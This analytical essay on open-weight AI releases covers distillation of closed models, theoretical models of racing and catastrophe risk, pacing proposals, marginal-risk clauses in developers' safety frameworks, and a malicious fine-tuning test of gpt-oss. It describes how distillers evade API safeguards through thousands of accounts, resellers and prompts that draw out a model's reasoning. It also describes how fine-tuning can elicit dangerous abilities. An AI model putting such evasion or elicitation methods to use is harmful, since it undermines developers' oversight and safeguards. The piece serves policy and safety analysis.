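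Closed developers therefore replace the original reasoning with a summary. This protects them only partly, because a customer can ask the model to explain a finished answer step by step, and the explanation may be useful training material even if it differs from the hidden reasoning. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had done this with Claude on a large scale. Some people also suspected that DeepSeek had used o1's outputs to start R1's training, which DeepSeek later denied. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied it from the API.

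Customer verification addresses the volume of requests that distillation requires. A developer can easily notice a single account that sends millions of requests, but the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each, which could pass for ordinary use. Creating thousands of accounts is much harder if each one requires a real person's identity document or a registered company. OpenAI introduced such a check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted to use some of its most advanced models through the API.

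Regional restrictions keep out the competitors these companies worry about most. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic already did not sell Claude there, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to any company more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China. One of its stated reasons was that such companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation.

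Resellers can get around these restrictions by buying access in a permitted country and passing requests on. Anthropic said in February 2026 that one such network had run more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic said it had built software to recognise patterns typical of distillation, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning, and was sharing technical clues with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It had also tightened checks on the types of account most often abused, such as those for education, security research and start-ups, and was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

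Anthropic has not published figures showing how well these defences work. The defences also burden honest users, who get less information about why a model failed, have to prove who they are, or lose access because of where their company's owners are based. An API that is useful to customers will always give competitors something to learn from, so these defences can make distillation slower and more expensive but can't prevent it.

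American companies disagree about how far the law should go. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter dated 24 July 2026, describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate technique. It calls for narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying and opposes sweeping restrictions. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also signed, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI defended distillation in general while continuing to hide its own models' reasoning. The two positions are consistent, because OpenAI gains from distilling its large models into cheaper ones and loses when competitors distill them.

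### How much of K3 came from distillation?

If K3 owed most of its ability to Claude or GPT models, better defences would set Chinese developers back a long way. Dean Ball of OpenAI and Lambert both doubted that it did. Uren reports that Lambert thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. For example, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which lets a model produce its own training data.

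Ball's view went against OpenAI's interest, but Lambert has a stake on the other side. His publication, Interconnects AI, signed the letter against sweeping restrictions.

The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million to Moonshot, more than four times the number of examples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models on R1's outputs. That is enough data to make a real difference if Moonshot used it well. But DeepSeek was teaching small models to imitate a much stronger one, while Moonshot was building a model of 2.8 trillion weights that came close to the best in the world, and a model learns less from imitating one that is only slightly better.

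The dates also limit how much of K3's performance the February complaint can explain. Artificial Analysis rated K3 level with Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released after the complaint, so the exchanges it described must have come from older, weaker versions of Claude. Moonshot could have continued with newer versions, as US officials alleged in July, but it would still have had to design, train and run a very large model itself.

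Distillation may well have saved Moonshot time, particularly in teaching K3 to use tools and carry out long programming tasks, but it is less likely to account for most of K3's performance. Only Moonshot could measure its contribution properly, by training the same model with and without the disputed data.

### Position or reaction?

The companies that published their strongest models differ in several ways from those that did not.

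| Developer | Strongest model | Weights at launch or soon after | Weaker open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | GPT-5 | Closed | gpt-oss |
| Meta, October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | Closed | Muse Spark Open |
| Alibaba, November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Other Qwen models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | None |
| Baidu, June 2025 | Ernie 4.5 | Open | – |
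| Moonshot, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | – |
| Amazon, December 2026 | Ergo | Open | – |

Companies that sold access to a model at or near the frontier, or said they had one, mostly kept it closed. Those that opened their best models were behind the leaders and had other goals. Baidu wanted users, Moonshot wanted recognition and a share of hosting revenue, and Amazon wanted cloud customers. Meta is the most useful comparison because it made opposite decisions about two models in the same week. It knew about K3 both times, and the difference was that one model was stronger than the other.

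How a company makes money seems to affect whether it publishes a model at least as much as the model's quality does. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, its best model at the time, although it was only 71 days behind the closed models, nearly as close as K3.1 Pro at 64 days. Meta earned almost all of its money from advertising that year, and publishing Llama cost it little.

A rival's release does not reliably predict whether a company will open its own models. After R1, OpenAI and Baidu released open-weight models and Anthropic did not. After K3, Amazon released the weights of its best model, while Meta and Alibaba kept theirs closed. R1 did influence some decisions, though. Li credited DeepSeek with changing Baidu's approach, OpenAI showed more of o3-mini's reasoning within weeks, and gpt-oss probably came out sooner than it otherwise would have. There is no comparable evidence yet that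 K3 led any company to publish or withhold a model.

With only seven companies, it is easy to find a pattern in their choices after the fact. A strong open release can also change a rival's position. Once R1 was freely available, OpenAI had less to lose from publishing a model like gpt-oss, but it still had reason to keep GPT-5 closed.

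## Whether open releases speed up or slow down the race

AI developers are in a race if competition makes them work faster or less carefully than they otherwise would. Theorists disagree about how openness affects such a race. Some argue that it narrows the gap between competitors, so a developer that takes the time to be careful is more likely to lose its lead. Others argue that developers gain nothing by rushing if they all share every finding immediately. Each conclusion follows from its assumptions, so the dispute is mainly about which assumptions fit releases like R1 and K3.

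### A small lead leaves little room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

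A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

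s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, up to 1. With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses 0.6, and the probability of disaster is 40%. If openness halves the lead to 0.15, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3 and the probability of disaster rises to 70%.

Extra teams add to the danger because the leading team is more likely to have a close rival. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the average probability of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

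These results do not show that openness shrinks the lead. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, supplied that part of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer's progress depends on its ideas and code, its computing power and its data.
2. If developers publish their ideas and code, only computing power and data still separate them, so more of them get close to the frontier.
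3. Making a powerful system safe may take extra time once the rest of it is finished, or may make it less capable.
4. A leader that does this work will lose its place if its lead is too small to cover the cost.
5. Among many close competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without the safeguards.

Bostrom concluded that openness "removes the option of pausing". In one example, safety work takes six months, and a team that pauses to do it in a tight race may lose the lead to a less careful developer.

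Bostrom still saw advantages in openness. It could stop a small group from monopolising the benefits of AI, and openness about safety methods and goals seemed good in every respect. He expected more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of research. It could even slow research, because companies that cannot profit from their ideas may invest less in finding them.

The second premise depends on who publishes. If the leader published everything, it would lose most of its lead over anyone with enough computing power. But R1 and K3 came from developers behind the frontier. Such a release brings other companies up to the publisher's level without moving the publisher closer to the leader, and the leader's nearest rival is usually another closed laboratory. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, only the runner-up's position matters to the leader once everyone knows where they stand.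 The leader would therefore have no reason to cut its precautions until someone used the release to get closer to it than the current runner-up is.

Openness could also help, because the leader's safety level depends on Δ ÷ e, its lead divided by enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies or discoveries could build trust and so reduce enmity. A release that halved both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader's safety level unchanged.

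### When nobody can get ahead

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached the opposite conclusion about openness in an ideal form. The argument has four premises:

1. A laboratory hurries partly because arriving early improves its chance of a commercial prize, such as leadership of the market.
2. It also hurries because a catastrophe would hurt every laboratory, and it ignores the others' losses.
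3. If all laboratories publish their findings at once, one laboratory's research moves everyone forward equally, so it cannot get a head start.
4. The same research adds to the danger of the one frontier they all share, so the laboratory can no longer gain speed for itself while others bear most of the added risk.

Each laboratory then prefers the pace that would be best for all of them together.

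In the model, three laboratories divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Safety research always gets 5%, and each laboratory chooses the share x that goes to capability research. The race covers a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

A larger x shortens this period and changes the cumulative hazard H. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Going more slowly gives safety knowledge time to build up, but also means more months with dangerous systems. V is the net fall in H when all the laboratories take one month longer.

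In Gan's model, each month by which a laboratory arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize against that rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much speed matters. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. In a race between three laboratories, a one-year lead over both rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning from 33%, when all three are level, to 55%.

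Suppose one of N level laboratories considers arriving a month sooner. It gains r, the monthly discount rate, because it receives its profits earlier. It also gains κ(N − 1)π ÷ N from a better chance at the prize, where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to win. Because it runs only one of the N projects, it adds V ÷ N to the hazard that everyone faces. The laboratories stop speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

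V ÷ N = r + κ(N − 1)π ÷ N, and therefore V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

A rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory changes the hazard by the full V. It does not affect any laboratory's chance of winning the prize, so the best common pace is where V = r.

With three laboratories, r at 0.25% and π at 0.5, racing laboratories stop where V is about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, they would stop at 0.25%. A racing laboratory therefore needs about 33 times as much added safety to justify a month's delay.

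Gan's Proposition 3 covers the case in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. The laboratories then share one frontier, which advances at a speed that depends on their average research share. If one of the three does more research, the average rises by a third of that increase. The time saved and the hazard added both shrink to a third, so the trade-off between them is the same as under a common rule, and V = r again.

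For example, suppose V is 6%. With separate frontiers, a laboratory that arrives a month sooner adds 2% to the shared hazard and gains 2.75%, almost all of it from the contest, so it speeds up. With a shared frontier, arriving a month sooner adds the full 6% to the hazard and each laboratory gains only 0.25%, so they slow down.

### What lies behind 18 and 69 months

Gan calculated how long the takeoff period would last in several cases:

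| | Computing spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Racing for a prize that does not reward speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or ideal publication | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. Only the 69 months is a result, since the 18 months was assumed.

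The laboratories still finish with a research share of only 0.06% because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing devoted to it. Research starts at about a twenty-ninth of the racing pace but doubles in speed every year.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the best common research share rises to 0.72%. The same formula for arrival dates gives a takeoff period of about 48 months. The common rule would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, so it would still help, but the benefit would be smaller.

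The case for delay also depends on safety research producing lasting knowledge. If it does not, a slower pace would only add months of exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow the laboratories down.

### How real releases differ from the ideal

In practice, a developer can use its findings for months while it trains and tests a model before releasing it. Gan notes that this gives the developer a head start for as long as the delay lasts. With κ at 0.075, a three-month head start multiplies its odds of beating a rival by 1.25 and a six-month one by 1.57, so the delay restores part of the contest.

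Developers that publish their weights keep much of their research private, so others can see what they built but only part of how they built it. More importantly, the leading laboratories do not publish their best models at all. They can study what DeepSeek and Moonshot publish, add it to their own unpublished work and stay ahead. Open releases by developers that trail them therefore do not end the competition among the leading laboratories.

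Foreign rivals benefit too, an effect that Gan leaves out. American laboratories might agree to share findings with one another, but anything they published online would also reach China. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a contest between the two countries could weaken safety practices and regulation. They add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

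If an American release helped Chinese developers catch up, it could strengthen calls in Washington to develop AI faster. But Bostrom observed that sharing ideas makes computing power more important. The country with more chips might therefore still keep its lead.

Partial openness could raise or lower the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model. A strong free model may reduce the profit from being the market leader. If the prize makes up 25% of what the laboratories stand to win instead of 50%, their research share falls from 50% to about 8%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. But a release may help another company join the race. A fourth laboratory raises the research share to 95%, shortens the takeoff period to 14.6 months and raises the probability of catastrophe to 81%.

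Gan did not have open-weight releases in mind when calculating these two cases. The second case also assumes that the total risk at a given pace of research is the same however many laboratories there are. If each project instead carries a fixed risk of its own, laboratories may do less research as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

### Why the models disagree

The two models differ most clearly when two developers are exactly level. Armstrong and colleagues find that the developers take no precautions at all, while in Gan's ideal case they slow to the best common pace. In Armstrong's older model, a level developer can win by being slightly less careful than its rival. Under immediate publication, any progress it makes is available to everyone, so it can't get ahead by cutting corners.

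R1 and K3 are closer to the first case, because the leading laboratories could still pull ahead in private. In Gan's equations, a leader also has slightly more reason to hurry as its lead shrinks if there isn't full publication. A laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other gains about 2.1% from each further month of head start, compared with 2.5% if all three are level.

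The models also treat safety differently. The main danger in the older model is that laboratories skip tests to save time, which they cannot do in Gan's model because it fixes each laboratory's safety effort. When Gan raised the safety share from 5% to 25% for everyone, racing laboratories increased their capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe still fell from 75% to 54%, but the faster research offset part of the benefit.

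*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that watch and respond to each other over time. Safety improves at a constant speed g, a fraction of the fastest speed at which a company can develop AI. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can race throughout or follow a strategy called pacing. Under pacing, the company behind always races, while the leader stops at a chosen distance above the safety level and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the companies are equally capable and not too far above the safety level, both pause.

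From a level start at the safety limit, they earn more by pacing together than by racing together if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the effective disaster rate under racing, α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If g is 0.6 and α − β is 5% a year, pacing is better for both once λ reaches 2% a year. But each company might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only stable outcome of the two when the danger is low and pacing the only one when it is high. In between, both are possible, so a close race does not have to be a careless one.

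Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take fewer risks when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Their teams choose a safety level once and cannot react later, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies benefit from information because they can react to it. An open release lets rivals closely examine a finished model, but not the one its developer is training next.

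All these arguments assume that being first brings some reward. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) warn that this reward may be small in AI, since later entrants can benefit from the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Open releases make following easier, which should reduce the reward further. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also note that the race may have no end point. Companies would then keep hurrying to stay ahead, especially when the gaps between them were small.

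The first argument seems more likely to be right about whether releases from developers behind the frontier speed up or slow down the race, though the effect is probably smaller than if a leading developer published its work. Gan's result supports a different policy, in which all the leading laboratories share their findings immediately, but none of them has proposed this.

### An experiment with an invented race

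In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other company to develop a technology.

In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

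Unsafe choices carried a risk only for players who won or tied. Their chance of losing all their earnings from the game was the fraction of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

After the first round, participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90%. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, did not predict their choices. A group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That is about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049 for each comparison).

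The rules help explain why a high risk deterred so few people. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. If the other does the same, they tie and earn 59 points each. If the other chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of losing it, even in the 90% group. That player's expected score is about 99 points. A tiny lead is worth a great deal, much as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

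Players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and this was the clearest pattern. In a regression that controlled for the player's own last choice and the gap between the two players, an opponent's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds that the player would choose Unsafe by 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

Some of this may reflect pairs in which both players took risks throughout. Among players whose own last choice was Safe, the main analysis found that the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for differences between pairs, the figure was only 1.3 (p = 0.057).

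The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step a player was behind (p = 0.048). This result was no longer significant when the regression left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After players had themselves chosen Unsafe, the estimates were reversed, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution against interpreting the results as causal.

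No one in the experiment published anything, so it provides little evidence about open releases themselves. A laboratory that falls behind after a rival's open release can download the model and learn from it, while a player who fell behind could catch up only by choosing Unsafe in rounds when the opponent chose Safe. The risk also fell entirely on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could hurt rivals and the public. At most, the experiment gives some reason to expect a company to copy risky behaviour it can see in a rival. It is poor evidence that falling behind an open model would make a laboratory careless.

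### How long can a leader wait?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In November, he proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles, covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, pacing the frontier, and a "speed limit".

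The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed training its next model. Parekh gives the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January.

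Suppose a leader is six months, or 180 days, ahead of the best open-weight models, and it waits W days. Let ℓ be the leader's speed during the wait and f the followers' speed, each as a fraction of normal. The lead that remains is

180 − (f − ℓ)W.

| During the wait | Lead left after 60 days | Lead left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops, followers keep their normal speed | 120 days | 90 days |
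| Leader works at half speed, followers at normal speed | 150 days | 135 days |
| Leader stops, followers slow to half speed | 150 days | 135 days |
| Leader stops, followers work at one and a half times normal speed | 90 days | 45 days |

In the simplest case, the wait uses up a third to a half of the lead. The second row may be more realistic, because the proposal restricts one use of the new model and the company's researchers could keep using older tools. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would shorten the lead by at most 14 days.

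Six months is a generous estimate of the lead in general ability, since the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on one index in early December 2026. If the leader made no progress while waiting, a 60-day wait would reduce that 93-day lead to 33 days, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to 3. Even a six-month lead would be used up by two 90-day waits if the followers did not have to wait as well.

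A law would make American rivals wait too, so none would lose ground to another, but Chinese developers of open-weight models could continue. A laboratory that waited alone would have less protection against losing ground, and the benefit to safety would be smaller. When one of the three laboratories in Gan's model slows to the best common pace, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the improvement a common rule would bring.

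The simplest case also assumes that followers advance at the same speed whatever the leader does. If they learn partly from the leader's public models, through distillation or by seeing which methods work, they will eventually have less to learn when it stops releasing new ones. They probably would not slow down much during the first 60 to 90 days, because a follower six months behind still has plenty to copy. They could speed up if the leader published more of its work while it waited. As they caught up, though, they would depend more on their own research, and a developer that could only copy would never overtake the leader.

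## How a release changes the safety standard applied to the next one

A developer deciding whether to publish a model can ask how dangerous the model is, or how much it would add to the danger that already exists, which is called its marginal risk. If criminals can already download a model that helps them write malicious software, an equally good one may make little difference to them. Published weights stay available, so each open release raises the baseline for later comparisons, and the next model of similar ability appears to add less danger.

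### How small additions build up

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly probability of a major attack is 1% before any open-weight model is good enough to help with it. A regulator allows any release that raises this probability by no more than 0.5 percentage points. Twenty developers then publish models, each a little better than the last, and each release adds 0.4 points. All twenty pass, and the probability reaches 9%. With a fixed ceiling of 3%, the regulator would have stopped approving releases after the fifth.

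In general, if Rₙ is the probability after n releases, the marginal risk of the latest one is Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. Adding up the marginal risks of all the releases gives

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

If each release may add at most d, n releases may together add as much as nd, and the rule does not limit n.

The order of releases also matters. Suppose one developer starts with a much stronger model that would raise the probability from 1% to 3% by itself. The regulator rejects it because it adds two percentage points. Five smaller releases then raise the probability to 3% anyway. If the rejected model is no more useful to attackers than the fifth of these, it now adds nothing, so the regulator approves it even though its abilities haven't changed.

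Two developers can each justify releasing a model by expecting the other to release one. Suppose the probability is 1% if neither publishes and 3% if either or both do. If each expects the other to publish, both will conclude that their own model adds nothing to the probability. If both then publish, the probability triples, although neither developer thinks it is responsible for the increase.

Small steps are also hard to detect. On a test of 70 tasks, about the number AISI used in its comparison of hacking ability, the score of a model that succeeds half the time has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a real improvement of three points could easily go undetected. Testers might truthfully report at each of twenty steps that the new model scored about the same as the last one, even though ability rose a long way overall.

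### What a fixed limit would give up

One remedy is an absolute limit, which bars any model above a certain level of danger, whatever else is available. Such a limit may block useful releases without preventing any harm. If the probability of an attack is already 3% because of released models that nobody can withdraw, blocking another model of the same ability leaves it at 3%, and the public loses whatever good that model would have done.

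That loss can include better defence. Hugging Face, quoted by Uren, says it used GLM-5.2 to study the break-in on its systems and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A strict limit on hacking ability might have kept such a model from the defenders, and it would not have hindered the attackers much if they already had something comparable.

A limit binds only the developers who accept it or whose governments enforce it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, to pass the same safety tests before companies may offer it in the United States. This would keep models that fail the tests out of lawful American products, but it would not remove copies of their weights from servers abroad, so the people most likely to misuse the models could still get them.

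This reply is convincing for a single decision, provided the new model resembles those already available. Benchmark scores alone can't establish that. A model that runs on a laptop may add more risk than a slightly stronger one that needs a cluster of expensive chips, because many more people can use it privately. A closed model is also a poor comparison for an open one, because its developer can still block accounts and add safeguards.

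The usual calculation also leaves out how a release affects later decisions. If publishing a model leads two other companies to lower their own safeguards, the release has created more danger than a test of the model can measure. An absolute limit shared by all the leading developers would avoid this problem. A company that adopted such a limit alone would bear most of the burden and could prevent only the harm that depended on its own models.

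### What the safety frameworks allow

The largest American developers each publish a safety framework, a set of rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. These frameworks mostly define dangerous ability by comparison with a fixed point in the past. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures misuse against a world without generative AI, and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* takes a similar approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for help with novel weapons.

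A rival's release can change what a company does about a model that has crossed one of these thresholds, but it does not make the model count as less capable.

| Framework | What a rival's model can affect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards OpenAI requires in an area where the rival's model is at the High or Critical level | OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |
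| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, and how well Google must protect the weights | An internal body reviews the decision |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether to go ahead although AI companies together pose a high risk | Anthropic must explain the comparison and the benefits; its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major role |
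| Meta, April 2026 | The models Meta uses for comparison, and possibly whether its own model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | A high-risk model still needs safeguards that reduce its risk to moderate |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune reported criticism of it then. The promise to stay more protective than the rival means little if the rival has published its weights, because users can turn off an open model's safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could let that figure fall to 10% and still be more protective. The main restraint would then be the condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully, which is itself a judgement about marginal risk. The duty to announce the change is more useful because it would let outsiders challenge that judgement.

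Under a less-noticed passage in the same framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Rivals' models can therefore influence an ordinary release decision without a separate announcement. When OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, it confirmed that it would keep using the Preparedness Framework.

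OpenAI might soon have reason to consider applying the clause to hacking. The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found that K3 helped with attacks and that its safeguards did not prevent this. But K3 was still far behind the leading closed models on the hardest tasks, and OpenAI would first have to confirm that an open model had reached its High level. Uren expects that open-weight models will soon be capable of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

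Google's clause is broader and has fewer conditions. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google can count this as evidence that its own release adds little risk. It does not promise to announce when it relies on this reasoning. It can also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if others protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, Google does not list rivals' models among the factors for judging a deployment, but the same exceptions apply to protecting the weights.

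Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, two of them in 2025. The latest introduced "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not among the most severe. Google can now also use the comparison with other public models for these lesser risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the update an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little external accountability.

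Anthropic's policy changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised in the first version, from September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

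A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy allowed for lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic's description of the old policy as a commitment to keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever other developers did is therefore a little too strong. The 2026 rewrite made the footnote's reasoning central to the policy.

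The rewrite also requires Anthropic to be more open about such decisions. It has to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the marginal argument as "you should see the other guy". If Anthropic relies on that argument, it has to describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

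Rivals can also push Anthropic's standards upwards. Anthropic makes two promises about highly capable models, meaning only those that can automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model of its own, it promises to delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protection. The second promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors lacks strong safeguards.

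Meta's framework contains less about competitors. Meta chooses a "reference class" of comparable models, including other companies', and uses it to anticipate a new model's risks and decide which tests it needs. A model can reach the highest risk level if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario in a way that safeguards cannot prevent. A company could argue that its model does not uniquely enable anything if a rival has already released a similar one. But a model counts as high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, and Meta's definition of that level does not depend on what rivals have released. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the same standards apply to open and closed models.

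It is unclear how much any open release contributed to these changes. OpenAI published its clause less than three months after R1 and cited the growing number of laboratories with frontier models as one reason for revising the framework, but it did not name DeepSeek. Anthropic rewrote its policy almost five months before K3. In the version that took effect on 8 July, eight days before K3's announcement, Anthropic still wrote that the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic was preparing for careless rivals in general, so the policy is not evidence that the company lowered its standards in response to a particular model.

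### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used both an absolute and a marginal test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first asked whether malicious users could train the larger model up to the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. It then asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

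In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a well-equipped attacker. They gave gpt-oss further training to bring out as much dangerous ability as possible, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks with access to a web browser, and for hacking, on security-competition puzzles in a programming environment. OpenAI kept these altered versions private. This was a demanding test because few attackers have OpenAI's training software and expertise.

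The altered versions still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed reasoning models, which was below the High level in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss had not reached that level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but Wallace and colleagues concluded that it did not substantially advance the open-weight frontier. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored as well or nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release the model.

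The decision depended only partly on what rivals had already released. The High level is defined relative to the tools of 2021, so gpt-oss would have passed the first test even if no other open model had existed. Earlier releases could help it pass the second test. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were both public by August 2025, and strong models like these made it less likely that gpt-oss would stand out among open models.

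A model that failed the first test and passed the second would have been a harder case. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards against misuse before a model at the High level is released. Two of the main kinds of safeguard it describes, monitoring and access control, don't work when people run the model on their own computers. OpenAI would have had to keep the weights private or argue that similar models were already available, and its choice would have shown which test mattered more.

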